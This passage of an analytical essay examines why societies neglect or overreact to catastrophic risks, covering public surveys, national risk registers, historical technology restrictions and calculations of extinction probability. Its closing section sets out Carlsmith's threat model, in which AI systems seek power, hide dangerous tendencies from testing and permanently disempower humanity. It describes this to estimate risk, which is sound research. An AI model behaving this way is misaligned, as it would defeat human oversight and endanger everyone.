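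Covid-19 does not fit the theory well. Leigh says many rich countries lacked enough protective equipment and testing capacity in early 2020, despite the warnings from SARS, H1N1, MERS, Ebola and Zika. A few smaller disasters may therefore do less to prepare the world for a very large one than Wiener's contrast with the commons implies.

Wiener also predicts that the public will worry less than experts about rare catastrophes, although it often worries more than they do about familiar dangers. For *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) ran surveys and experiments in the United States and China between 2022 and 2024. In both American surveys, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction in the next hundred years was 5%. The Chinese median for this century was 15%, although the difference between the countries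 was not statistically significant. Both medians are close to or above the 6% median that Coleman and colleagues cite from a survey of specialists in extinction risk.

The public doesn't seem to rate extinction as less likely than specialists do, but it gives prevention a lower priority. Coleman and colleagues asked how likely extinction would have to be before preventing it became society's highest priority. The median answer was 30% in the United States and 40% in China, whereas many specialists would set the threshold far lower because so much is at stake.

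### Large numbers and absent generations

Wiener's last psychological mechanism is mass numbing, in which people's concern doesn't grow in proportion to the number of victims. The difference between four million deaths and five million is hard to feel, though a single death in the family is a tragedy. If officials and voters think this way, they will devote far too little to the largest disasters relative to small ones.

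Coleman and colleagues asked 1,000 Americans how likely human extinction would have to be to become the world's top priority. Half of them first answered a similar question about a risk to a city of one million people. Thinking about the city first cut the median threshold for extinction from 20% to 9.5%, so people do adjust when something draws their attention to the scale. But it didn't make them more willing to put extinction ahead of healthcare or education. In another experiment, 10 to 15 minutes of training in multiplying probabilities by consequences lowered people's median estimate of the chance of extinction from 12% to 5%, but it didn't change their priorities either. Coleman and colleagues suggest that people's priorities may be fairly fixed and have little to do with their stated beliefs about probability.

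People might also count the dead correctly but leave out those who would never be born. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, examined this with a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Most participants ranked no catastrophe as the best outcome, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity as worse, and one that kills everyone as the worst. Someone who also thinks the step from 80% to 100% is worse than the step from 0% to 80% regards extinction as uniquely bad, because only extinction rules out recovery.

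Schubert and colleagues put the question to 1,251 people in Britain, 855 in the United States and 196 Oxford students, as well as 71 people who considered reducing existential risk their most important cause. Each participant saw only one version of the question. In one version, the victims were zebras. In another, the catastrophe left people unable to have children instead of killing them. A third added a reminder to consider the long-term consequences. In a fourth, survivors would recover and go on to have a very long future with no war or crime and far less suffering. The table gives the share who judged extinction uniquely bad.

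| Version | Britain | United States | Oxford students | People focused on existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | not asked | not asked |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | not asked | not asked |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% | not asked | not asked |
| Utopian future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

These percentages cover only participants who first ranked the three outcomes in the expected order. In the plain version, 83% of the British group did so but only 66% of the students, which left 65 students. In the two public samples, the differences between the plain version and the alternatives were statistically significant, except for the American result for sterility, which narrowly missed significance. The utopian future also had a statistically significant effect on the students.

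Schubert and colleagues conclude that most people focus on the immediate deaths and overlook the long term unless someone points it out. The zebra version supports this, since people presumably feel less for individual zebras and so can focus more on the species. But with eight billion people alive, the first step kills 6.4 billion and the second 1.6 billion, so anyone who cares only about people now alive should find the first step worse, as the majority did when asked the plain question. To disagree, one has to value future generations or something else that would end with humanity, such as its knowledge and culture.

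The experiments are therefore good evidence of what people overlook but weaker evidence of why governments spend so little, though Schubert and colleagues suggest the result could partly explain this. Ignoring future people doesn't justify current spending, because the benefits of spending more would exceed the costs even if only people alive today counted. The reminder's effect also suggests that the usual answer is partly a first reaction, and participants who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to call extinction uniquely bad.

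The original team carried out the American and student replications. When Schubert and colleagues asked whether extinction would be bad at all, 78% of 183 Americans said it would. Coleman and colleagues later repeated only this simpler question, and 69% and 66% of two American samples and 70% of a Chinese one agreed. Most of the rest said extinction would be neither good nor bad. All these studies used online panels or volunteers. ORI, a research institute in Oregon, plans nationally representative surveys for *The End of the World*, a project it began in May 2025.

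### The official record

Recchia and Belfield call Britain a world leader in assessing all kinds of national hazards together, so the omissions from its National Risk Register are informative. The register covers acute risks, meaning separate events that call for an emergency response. According to a government answer in Parallel Parliament's *Climate Change*, these events are likely to occur within two to five years. Professional Security's *UK risk register digest* adds that the five-year horizon applies only to non-deliberate risks, so it does not apply to attacks with engineered pathogens. The Cabinet Office says it excludes slower, long-term risks to keep the register usable for emergency planners.

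UK officials describe a "reasonable worst case" for each risk and score its impact on a five-level scale. The UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) rates the impact of a pandemic as catastrophic and its likelihood as 5–25%, assuming that up to half the population falls ill. Because catastrophic is the top level, the scale can't distinguish a pandemic from which Britain would recover in a few years from one that left no survivors. That difference matters a great deal to a government deciding how much to spend on prevention, though it hardly matters to a hospital manager deciding how many beds to prepare.

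Britain has begun to fill some of the gap. The UK Government's *Chronic risks analysis* (2025) covers 26 medium- and long-term risks, including some from technology and biology. In its response to the Covid-19 inquiry, the UK Government (2025) also refers to internal operational plans for each catastrophic risk. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, had argued after the 2023 register that the government should assess extreme risks over 15 to 25 years. The register is a handbook for emergencies, and the government does some of its longer-term thinking elsewhere, so critics who point only to the register overstate the neglect.

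The US Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act in 2022. In *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*, a review for two international organisations, Sundaram and Mani (2025) explain that the Act requires officials to assess such risks and account for them in national disaster planning. Its examples include nuclear war, severe pandemics, asteroids and accidental or deliberate threats from emerging technologies. RAND, a research organisation that often works for the US government, published the resulting assessment in 2024. RAND examined six hazards, including AI, and concluded that the overall risk had been rising and would probably keep rising over the next decade. The US government has therefore considered these risks, but the assessment does not commit anyone to spending money on them.

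The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans the development and stockpiling of biological weapons. Sundaram and Mani note that it has no system for verifying that members comply and that its low budget is a frequent cause for concern. In *The Precipice*, Ord put the budget at $1.4 million a year, less than that of an average McDonald's restaurant. Free-riding seems a poor explanation for such a small budget, since any rich member could easily afford to double it. Inattention is a better explanation, or perhaps members are reluctant to strengthen a body that might one day ask to inspect their laboratories.

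Spending on AI safety is harder to measure. Shulman and Thornley's figure of less than $100 million a year gives an idea of the scale when they wrote, but comparing it with total investment in AI depends on what counts as safety. Teaching a model to follow instructions makes it safer in some respects and also easier to sell. If that work is included, companies spend heavily on safety, but the total is much smaller if only work to prevent loss of control counts.

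### What citizens say they want

Surveys suggest that voters care about these risks, so governments that spend little on them are probably not just carrying out voters' wishes. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) reports on a 2023 American survey in which 72.4% agreed that the safety of AI is one of the most important issues in the world today. In the same survey, 47.9% agreed that AI is likely to cause human extinction, and 57.2% agreed that humanity will be able to control powerful AI systems. These figures total more than 100%, so at least 5% of participants agreed with both statements. Some people agree with any statement in a survey, and others may have thought that people would be able to control AI but would fail to do so.

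The wording of a survey question can greatly change how much priority the public appears to give extinction risk. When Coleman and colleagues asked Americans whether reducing this risk should be the very highest priority of governments and society, 62.7% agreed. When they asked another American sample to rank it among eight issues, it came sixth on average. It ranked behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of only transport and car crashes.

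Americans in the first of these samples also said how much of the world's income should go towards preventing extinction. Their median answer was 11%, while they thought the world already spends 2%. Two percent of world income is about $2 trillion a year, more than 600 times what the United States spent on biosecurity in 2019. People who believe the world already spends that much have less reason to complain to their representatives. Leigh suggests that the misunderstanding persists because one voter has almost no influence over global risks and so gains little personally from learning about them.

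### Other reasons for spending little

A small budget does not by itself show that a government has underweighted a risk. Officials may have examined the danger and judged it very unlikely, or they may believe it is serious but that extra money would achieve nothing, which can easily be true of a young research field with few trained people. A government may also do more about a risk than its budget shows. Banning a dangerous experiment costs little, and spending on ordinary hospitals and diplomacy protects people from catastrophes without being labelled as catastrophe prevention.

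These defences are weak for pandemics. The British government puts the chance of a catastrophic one at 5–25%, so it can hardly call the danger remote. It also knows of useful things to buy, such as protective equipment and systems for detecting new pathogens. This makes a good case that governments neglected pandemics before Covid-19, though most of the evidence concerns disasters far short of extinction.

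The defences of giving these risks little weight are stronger for AI. An official who put the risk of extinction at 0.1%, and who knew only of large and inefficient safety programmes, could follow Jones's model and spend nothing on them. If the same official put the risk at 10%, they would need a very good argument that no programme could help to justify spending nothing. The incentives Leigh and Weil describe give companies a reason to take too little care at either level of risk, but how much that neglect matters depends heavily on which estimate is closer to the truth.

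## How societies have treated earlier technological dangers

Governments have blocked or severely hindered several technologies that were probably safer than what people used instead, even though short terms of office, free-riding and weak liability should, in theory, lead governments to neglect new dangers. Some scholars conclude that overreaction is the more common mistake, and that anyone who proposes to slow a technology should first examine the harm that earlier restrictions caused.

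### The case that societies overreact

*Perception of risk* (Slovic, 1987) reviewed research on how people judge hazards. When people rated dozens of hazards on qualities such as familiarity and control, they tended to rate certain qualities together. Hazards high in *dread risk* feel uncontrollable, could kill many people at once and often fall on people who get none of the benefit. Hazards high in *unknown risk* are new, invisible or slow to do harm. Laypeople's judgements of risk depended mostly on dread, while experts' judgements followed the number of deaths a year. In one comparison of 30 activities and technologies, members of the League of Women Voters ranked nuclear power as the most dangerous, while experts ranked it 20th, as less dangerous than swimming or bicycles.

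Dread is partly reasonable, because people can fairly object more to a danger that strangers impose on them than to one they choose, and because dread also reflects the chance of a very large disaster. If experts count only past deaths, they will judge a technology safe when it hasn't killed anyone yet, even if it might kill everyone.

In *Probability Neglect*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2002) uses the title phrase for the less defensible habit of focusing on how bad an outcome would be while giving too little weight to how likely it is. He relies on an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee, who asked people what they would pay to avoid either a $20 penalty or a painful but harmless electric shock. When the chance of the bad outcome rose from 1% to 99%, the median payment rose from $1 to $18 for the penalty but only from $7 to $10 for the shock.

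Sunstein's own experiment is less conclusive. He asked 83 law students what they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. Making the risk ten times larger raised the average payment by 173% when he described the cancer plainly and by 81% when he described it gruesomely. The difference between those increases was not statistically significant. In both versions, payments rose far less than the tenfold change in risk would warrant, and all of them were hypothetical.

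Probability neglect can also make people ignore a danger. Sunstein cites a study in which 90% of people said they would not wear a seatbelt after learning that the chance of dying was 0.00000025 per trip. People seem to sort risks into "safe" and "unsafe", pay almost nothing to reduce the first kind and overpay to eliminate the second. If so, we should expect long periods of indifference and then a sudden jump in concern, usually after a vivid event. A frightened public may also react in much the same way to a one-in-a-million risk and a one-in-ten risk, although the two require very different policies.

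The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky thought that demanding safety was dangerous. He wrote *Trial Without Error* (1979) days after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. He argued that early versions of any technology are unreliable, and that engineers make later versions safer by finding out what goes wrong. If a society forbids every trial until someone proves it will do no harm, engineers can't learn this way, and people keep living with the hazards they already have. The steam engine would not have met that requirement. Money spent guarding against imagined disasters is also unavailable when an unexpected one happens.

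According to Contemporary Thinkers, Wildavsky also argued that banning a slightly toxic chemical with a long record of use may push people towards a substitute that is less well understood. He therefore preferred resilience (the ability to recover from harm) to anticipation (the attempt to prevent it).

This argument only works if people survive the errors. Wildavsky partly allowed for that. He would have taken precautions against the most likely or most dangerous evils, and he would have limited nuclear power if it had been about to dominate the energy industry. According to the publisher's summary of *Searching for Safety*, he also accepted some attempts to prevent large-scale harm. His argument is strong against a rule that treats every new technology as a potential catastrophe, but it gives little help in identifying the technologies that could cause one.

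### Nuclear power

Nuclear power is the best evidence for Wildavsky's side. *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), by the research group AI Impacts, examines its history. In the United States, local protests stopped a plant at Bodega Bay in California in the early 1960s, and regulators later repeatedly tightened safety rules, sometimes while plants were under construction. Reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much. After 1978, companies started no reactor that they went on to complete until 2013, when work began on two at Vogtle in Georgia.

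AI Impacts estimates that if better rules let nuclear plants take over another 20% of American electricity, replacing coal would save about $16 billion and 20,000 lives a year. Replacing natural gas would save about 2,000 lives a year and almost no money, apart from the benefit to the climate. Coal is the fairer comparison for the 1980s, but its share of American electricity fell from 45% in 2010 to 20% in 2022, so the gas figures are a better guide to what better rules would save now. The financial estimate assumes that regulation caused most of the expense of nuclear plants. This is plausible because South Korea builds reactors for about a quarter of the American price, although its wages and supply chains differ too.

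After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Angela Merkel's government decided to close every German reactor, and the last shut in April 2023. The Japanese government has confirmed one death from the accident's radiation. In the working paper *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2019) estimated that the phase-out cost about $12 billion a year, because coal plants and imports replaced much of the lost electricity. In the published version, Jarvis and colleagues (2022) lowered this to between €3 billion and €8 billion. Most of the estimated cost is the value of lives lost to air pollution, so the estimate depends heavily on the value the analyst gives each life. Even the lower range far exceeds their estimate of what Germany gained by avoiding accidents and nuclear waste.

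The largest estimate comes from a draft paper on the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, discussed in Marginal Revolution's *The Unseen Fallout* (2024). The paper calculates that the reaction to Chernobyl resulted in 389 fewer nuclear plants worldwide over 38 years and the loss of more than 318 million years of life in democracies. The economist Alex Tabarrok, who wrote the post, thinks the draft's measure of harm from pollution is on the high side but its conclusion is almost certainly right.

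A rough check suggests that the figure is very high, since it implies over 800,000 years of life lost for each plant not built. A large reactor produces about eight terawatt-hours of electricity a year. AI Impacts uses a figure of 25 deaths per terawatt-hour for coal, so generating the same electricity from coal would cause about 200 deaths a year. If each victim lost ten years of life, running the reactor instead for 38 years would save about 76,000 years of life, less than a tenth of what the draft implies. Plants with several reactors, or in crowded places with dirtier air, would save more. It is also uncertain how much of the decline Chernobyl caused. Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power* rejects that explanation in its title, and new construction in the United States had dried up eight years before the accident.

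These disputes affect how large the loss is, but probably not whether there is one. In 2005 a group of United Nations agencies and affected governments projected up to 4,000 eventual deaths among the people most exposed to radiation from Chernobyl. By AI Impacts' lower estimate, forgoing nuclear power causes that many American deaths every two years. None of these estimates counts any effect on the spread of nuclear weapons, which civilian reactors can make easier. This omission matters for existential risk, but concern about proliferation can't justify closing reactors in countries that could already build a bomb.

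### Genetically modified crops

The European Union approved no new genetically modified (GM) crops between 1998 and 2004, and European farmers still grow very few. Many other governments have also restricted them. In 2016 the US National Academies found no evidence that eating GM food was riskier than eating conventional food. The danger people feared therefore appears to have been small or absent, though a review of existing crops doesn't show that every future one will be safe.

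Estimates of the income farmers lose when GM crops are banned vary by place. The agricultural economists Wilhelm Klümper and Matin Qaim pooled 147 studies in 2014 and found that GM crops raised yields by 22% and farmers' profits by 68% on average, with larger gains in developing countries. But the National Academies found no sign in national data that GM crops had sped up the growth of American yields. A ban therefore probably costs a poor farmer with severe pest problems much more than a rich one with good pesticides.

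The best-known claim about lives lost to delay concerns Golden Rice, which scientists engineered to supply vitamin A to people whose diets lack it. Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated in 2014 that India had lost at least 1.4 million years of life because of a decade of delay. The anthropologist Glenn Stone and the development researcher Dominic Glover replied in 2016 that activists were not the main obstacle, because breeders had still not produced a variety that yielded as well as ordinary rice. If they are right, regulation did not cause most of that loss. But regulation can slow the field trials that breeders need, so the two explanations overlap. The Philippines approved Golden Rice for commercial planting in 2021, and a court there halted it in 2024.

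Resistance to GM crops looks like an overreaction, though nobody has measured the harm well. Such mistakes can last because the people making them bear little of the harm. A consumer in Europe loses almost nothing by refusing GM food, while a child who might have benefited from GM rice lives in another country and has no say.

### Restraint in biology

Biologists have sometimes restricted their own research before any accident happened. In July 1974 eleven scientists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues worldwide to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genes from different organisms. They feared, among other things, that bacteria carrying genes from tumour viruses might escape and spread cancer. In February 1975 about 150 people, mostly biologists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work under precautions matched to its estimated danger.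 The US National Institutes of Health turned the precautions into rules in 1976 and later relaxed them as researchers gained experience.

The pause delayed most laboratories by about seven months, and the riskiest experiments waited longer. No known outbreak has come from recombinant DNA research, so the fear was probably exaggerated. Still, Asilomar let researchers find that out without giving up much. Containment kept errors small enough to learn from, as Wildavsky's method requires. Berg warned in 2008 that the approach depended on publicly funded scientists acting early, and that it would be too late once company scientists dominated a field.

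The American pause on gain-of-function research, which can give a microbe new abilities, was narrower and came from the government. In October 2014 the White House stopped new federal funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more infectious or more deadly. The pause affected about twenty existing projects, though officials later exempted several. It ended in December 2017, when the government began to review risky proposals one at a time, but officials reviewed only a handful of projects under that system. The government announced a broader policy in 2024. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to replace it and stopped federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function work until new rules were ready.

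Nobody has a good estimate of how much harm the first pause did, though some virologists said it delayed work on vaccines and on surveillance of new strains. There was already evidence of the danger, since the SARS virus had escaped from a Beijing laboratory in 2004 and killed a researcher's mother. No enhanced virus has been proven to have caused a pandemic, and the origin of Covid-19 remains in dispute. The pause's clearer fault was that a funding rule does not bind a private company or a foreign laboratory that takes no American money.

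In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* against making mirror bacteria. Many of the molecules in living things can come in two mirror-image forms, like left and right gloves. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars, and mirror bacteria would reverse both. Immune systems recognise invaders largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to stop such bacteria. Viruses and other natural enemies might fail too, and the bacteria could spread through people, animals and crops. Nobody could build mirror bacteria yet, and the scientists thought it would take at least a decade.

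Kate Adamala, one of the 38, had been working towards a mirror cell and gave up the project. Scientists and funders discussed the danger at meetings in Paris and Manchester in 2025, and UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a global moratorium on creating mirror organisms. Scientists and funders still disagree about which earlier steps in the research to restrict. Single mirror-image molecules can't reproduce and may make long-lasting medicines, but the tools for producing them could also make a complete organism easier to build.

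So far this restraint has required little sacrifice, because no one is waiting to sell a product based on mirror bacteria. The danger is hard to confirm or rule out safely. Researchers can test mirror molecules against parts of the immune system, but a full trial requires the organism itself, and one escape might be irreversible.

### The ozone layer

Manufacturers introduced chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) around 1930 as a safe replacement for refrigerants that could poison people or catch fire. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland showed that CFCs could destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere, which shields living things from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC aerosol sprays in 1978. British scientists reported severe ozone loss over Antarctica in 1985, and governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol in 1987. They at first promised only to cut production, but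 soon agreed to a phase-out, which rich countries largely completed by 1996 and developing countries by 2010.

The Montreal Protocol addressed a real danger, the depletion of the ozone layer, at a cost far below its expected benefits. In the late 1980s, the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the Protocol would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mainly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. The benefits would have been about $1.4 trillion even if the United States had acted alone, so free-riding was much less of an obstacle than usual. The Protocol also restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and rich members paid poorer ones to switch to other chemicals.

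The chemical industry resisted at first, then found substitutes sooner than it had predicted. Wildavsky's warning about substitutes partly came true, since many of the new chemicals are powerful greenhouse gases, and governments agreed in 2016 to cut those as well. But the history of CFCs also counts against his case for trial and error, because CFCs were in use for more than forty years before anyone noticed the danger, and the damage will take decades more to repair.

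### Nuclear weapons

By the early 1960s, fallout from nuclear tests was turning up in milk and in children's teeth. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere, in space and under water. France continued atmospheric tests until 1974 and China until 1980. A treaty banning all nuclear explosions followed in 1996 but has never come into force, because several countries whose ratification it requires have not ratified it. Even so, only North Korea is known to have tested a weapon between mid-1998 and 2025.

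The 1963 ban on atmospheric nuclear tests reduced a danger to health that parents could see, but it did almost nothing about the risk of nuclear war. The American, British and Soviet governments gave up little because they moved their tests underground. Governments went on building weapons that might end civilisation, and the world's stockpile roughly doubled, reaching about 70,000 warheads in 1986.

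Efforts to limit the number of nuclear-armed countries did better than many people expected. President Kennedy worried in 1963 that there might be 15 to 25 by the 1970s, but there are nine today. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has been in force since 1970. Matthijs Maas, a researcher on AI governance, reports in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) that countries abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they had started or considered. They gave up a powerful deterrent, though many could rely on an American or Soviet security guarantee. The treaty does not explain every decision to abandon a programme, and North Korea left it before testing a bomb.

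### What separates the cases

| Restricted activity | Visible harm beforehand | Substitute | Who could do it | Ease of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Rare accidents | Coal, gas, now also wind and solar | Large utilities | Easy |
| GM crops | None | Conventional seed | Few developers, many farmers | Moderate |
| Recombinant DNA | None | Waiting a few months | A small group of laboratories | Hard |
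| Gain-of-function research | Escapes of other viruses | Less risky experiments, for some purposes | Specialist laboratories | Hard |
| CFCs | Ozone loss | Other chemicals | A few large manufacturers | Easy in the atmosphere |
| Atmospheric tests | Fallout | Underground tests | A few governments | Easy |
| More nuclear-armed countries | Hiroshima and Nagasaki | An ally's protection | Industrial states | Moderate |
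| Mirror bacteria | None | Mirror molecules | A few laboratories, eventually more | Hard |

Visible harm helps people agree on restrictions, but they can agree without it, and it doesn't reliably show how large a danger is. Easy substitutes seem to matter more. In almost every row of the table, those who accepted the restriction could get most of what they wanted in another way, or lost only a little time. Substitutes also explain why restrictions on nuclear power could do so much damage unnoticed. People still had electricity from coal, and nobody could tell which deaths from lung disease the coal had caused.

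Detection matters most when someone has a strong reason to cheat. The Soviet Union joined the ban on biological weapons but secretly ran an enormous weapons programme. Biologists kept to the 1974 pause without inspectors, but they all knew each other and few expected to gain from breaking it. Eight cases can't show how much each condition contributes, especially since the CFC case had nearly all the helpful ones.

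AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* covers other valuable technologies that someone declined to pursue because of the harm to others. One is cooling the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere. AI Impacts estimates that this would cost $1–10 billion a year and might be worth $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century, yet opposition from scientists and environmental groups has stopped even small experiments. Another is deliberately infecting volunteers to test vaccines. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates that this could have saved between 100,000 and a million lives during Covid-19 and been worth $1–10 trillion.

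Those figures are order-of-magnitude estimates of the benefit to society, and a company that sold a vaccine two months earlier would have captured only a small part of it. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* calls this the biggest reason to doubt that anyone resisted a strong temptation. Restraint is harder with AI because developers can sell each improved model. Maas similarly finds that past restraint was easier when a project needed many years of work before it earned anything, when one institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it, and that these conditions are weak or missing for AI.

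Nuclear power also sets too low a standard for restraining AI. Two reactors are roughly twice as dangerous as one, so a country that builds half as many removes about half the risk. But if a single AI system could endanger everyone, as AI Impacts notes, stopping most developers would not be enough.

### What is missing from the record

Maas thinks we underestimate how often societies have shown restraint with technology, because people forget weapons that were never built, such as the ten-gigaton bomb that Edward Teller proposed. He has gathered about 160 candidate cases, but many still need investigation and some may not be restraint at all. For example, he attributes the decline of early electric cars partly to a feeling that petrol cars were more masculine, but poor batteries are a simpler explanation. Nobody can work out how often societies held back without a list of all the dangerous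 technologies they could have built.

The historical record is much less reliable as evidence of underreaction, because historians can study only the dangers that humanity survived. If nine worlds out of ten had destroyed themselves in the Cold War, historians in the tenth would still find an unbroken record of survival, and some would conclude that people had worried too much. The record can show that societies overreact to nuclear power, because evidence survives of the harm from both too much caution and too little, but it can't show that they have been careful enough about extinction.

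Successful prevention can make the original warning look exaggerated. If governments had banned CFCs before the ozone layer thinned, the ban might now look like an overreaction. The Asilomar warning about recombinant DNA is unusual because researchers could check it by later doing the experiments under containment.

### A different mistake for each kind of danger

The evidence does not show that societies generally overreact to technological dangers or generally neglect them. Societies have been too strict with technologies that people dread and whose benefits are small for each person or go to people elsewhere. Nuclear power is by far the best-documented example. Societies were slow to notice the gradual global danger from CFCs, but dealt with it well once they could measure the damage and buy substitutes. Small communities of biologists have acted early against speculative dangers and gave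 up little by doing so, but the limits they adopted did not always bind outsiders.

Societies have most neglected the dangers of technologies that give their owners power over rivals. Germany closed its last reactors in 2023 to remove a small risk, when nine governments held about 12,000 nuclear warheads. Reactors and warheads rely on the same physics, and people strongly feared radiation from both. Germany acted on that fear because it could replace the reactors with coal and imports, but the nuclear-armed governments kept their warheads because none believed it could safely do without them.

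## Estimating the probability by calculation

There are no past human extinctions to count, so researchers have tried to calculate the probability of one from how long humans have survived, the steps that would lead to a catastrophe, and the physics of a particular danger. The arithmetic is simple, and most disputes are about its inputs.

### How long humanity has lasted

A hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that a disaster happens now, given that it has not happened yet. If humanity faces a constant hazard rate of *r* per year, then

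P(surviving *T* years) = e^(−rT)

At an extinction rate of one in 10,000 per year, a species would have a chance of e^(−20), or about one in 500 million, of lasting 200,000 years. *Homo sapiens* has lasted at least that long, so its true rate has almost certainly been lower.

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, used this reasoning to set an upper limit on the risk of extinction from all natural causes together, including undiscovered ones. They calculated the annual extinction rate, *r*, at which humanity would have a one-in-ten chance of surviving 200,000 years. Setting e^(−200,000r) equal to 0.1 gives *r* = 2.3/200,000, or one in 87,000 per year (about 0.1% per century). A one-in-a-million chance of survival corresponds to a rate of one in 14,000 per year (about 0.7% per century), and they treat anything higher as practically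 ruled out. If the record starts with the genus *Homo* two million years ago, the one-in-ten limit falls to one in 870,000 per year.

The calculation compares how well different rates fit the record, so it does not establish a 90% chance that the rate is below one in 87,000. Someone with strong independent reasons to expect a high rate would need a stricter standard before rejecting one.

A species' record of survival may be misleading because only survivors can look back on it. Suppose a species always takes exactly 200,000 years to develop the science it needs to date its own fossils. Every species that gets that far will find that it has survived for 200,000 years, whether natural hazards are mild or severe, so the record will provide no evidence of how dangerous those hazards are.

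Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reply that the timing is unlikely to be so rigid. Suppose science arises by chance, after a million years on average, and natural hazards usually destroy a species within 1,000 years. Nearly all such species die out before they can study fossils. The few that succeed typically do so after about 1,000 years, so they find a short record of their own survival. A long record is therefore still evidence of a low extinction rate. In this version of the model, correcting for the bias raises the one-in-ten limit by at most about 60% and the one-in-a-million limit by about 20%.

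The bias is severe only if science was extremely unlikely to arise early. When Snyder-Beattie and colleagues adjusted their models until a rate of one in 14,000 fitted the human record comfortably, the chance of science arising within 10,000 years fell below one in a trillion. They find odds that low implausible, partly because art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa up to 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before they became widespread in Europe. This is suggestive at best, since cave art is much weaker evidence than fossil dating. Their comparisons with other records are more persuasive because they depend little on whether our own species was lucky. *Homo erectus* lasted over 1.7 million years, and asteroids at least five kilometres across hit the Earth about once every six million years.

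### Why the record doesn't cover new technology

The limit applies only to hazards that have stayed constant or declined over those 200,000 years. For the 81 years since the first nuclear weapons, the same one-in-ten calculation gives a limit of 2.3/81, or 2.8% per year. At that rate, a catastrophe within a century would be 94% likely. For AI systems more capable than people, *T* is zero, so the calculation gives no limit.

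Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think human-made risks are probably larger than natural ones, though they admit that this relies far more on speculation. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war at between one in three and even. If one in a thousand nuclear wars would cause human extinction, the risk of extinction that year was at least one in 3,000, over four times their most cautious limit on natural risk. But this conclusion depends completely on the one-in-a-thousand figure, which is only an illustration.

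Even the risk from natural hazards may have changed. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the field by ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins (2025), cites the researcher Seth Baum's warning that the survival record doesn't reflect the fragility of modern civilisation. Air travel can spread a new disease worldwide within weeks, and a government might mistake a small asteroid for a nuclear attack. But there are also far more people now, living in many more places. For a natural disease to pose a one-in-1,000 annual risk of extinction, modern conditions would need to have made it at least 14 times as dangerous as the most cautious limit allows.

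### Multiplying the steps to an AI catastrophe

To estimate the probability of a disaster that has never occurred, an analyst can list the steps that would lead to it, estimate the probability of each step assuming the earlier ones have happened, and multiply these probabilities. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021) is the best-known example for AI. Carlsmith, who then worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, considers AI systems that outperform the best people at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or political strategy, that make and carry out plans, and that can predict what power over people would let them do. He asks whether, by 2070, such systems will cause an existential catastrophe by permanently disempowering nearly all of humanity.

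| Step, by 2070 | Probability given the earlier steps | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than versions that would seek power in unintended ways but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
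| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| The result is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The numbers are Carlsmith's own judgements. He gives the third step only 40% because he expects ordinary testing to expose many dangerous tendencies, though a system might hide them and a careless company might use the system anyway. He is also unsure about the fifth step, because people who had suffered a trillion dollars of damage, about six times what Hurricane Katrina cost, might stop the problem before they lost control altogether.

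Carlsmith says his overall estimate moved between 1% and 10% with his mood. Low values for every step gave him about 1%, and high values gave about 40%. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%, without publishing new figures for the steps. Faster progress in AI cannot explain the whole change, because certainty about the first two steps would raise the product only to 9.9%. He must also have become more worried about a later step, or about catastrophes that don't follow these steps.

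### Too many steps, or too few routes

Multiplying the probabilities of many steps can give a low result even when the case for each step is strong. Someone who gives each step 90% because they hesitate to go higher will get 53% from six steps and 12% from twenty. People also find it hard to judge a later step as if the earlier ones had happened. By the fifth step, AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage, so the world's defences have presumably failed several times. A reader who pictures today's world when estimating that step will probably choose too low a number.

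Carlsmith recognises both problems and tried a version with three steps. He gave them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which again multiply to about 5%. But he had deliberately kept his answers consistent, so the agreement is only weak evidence that the number of steps made no difference. He also points out that a short chain can hide necessary conditions. The single step "AI takes control", for example, requires that someone builds the system, that its objectives are wrong and that nobody stops it.

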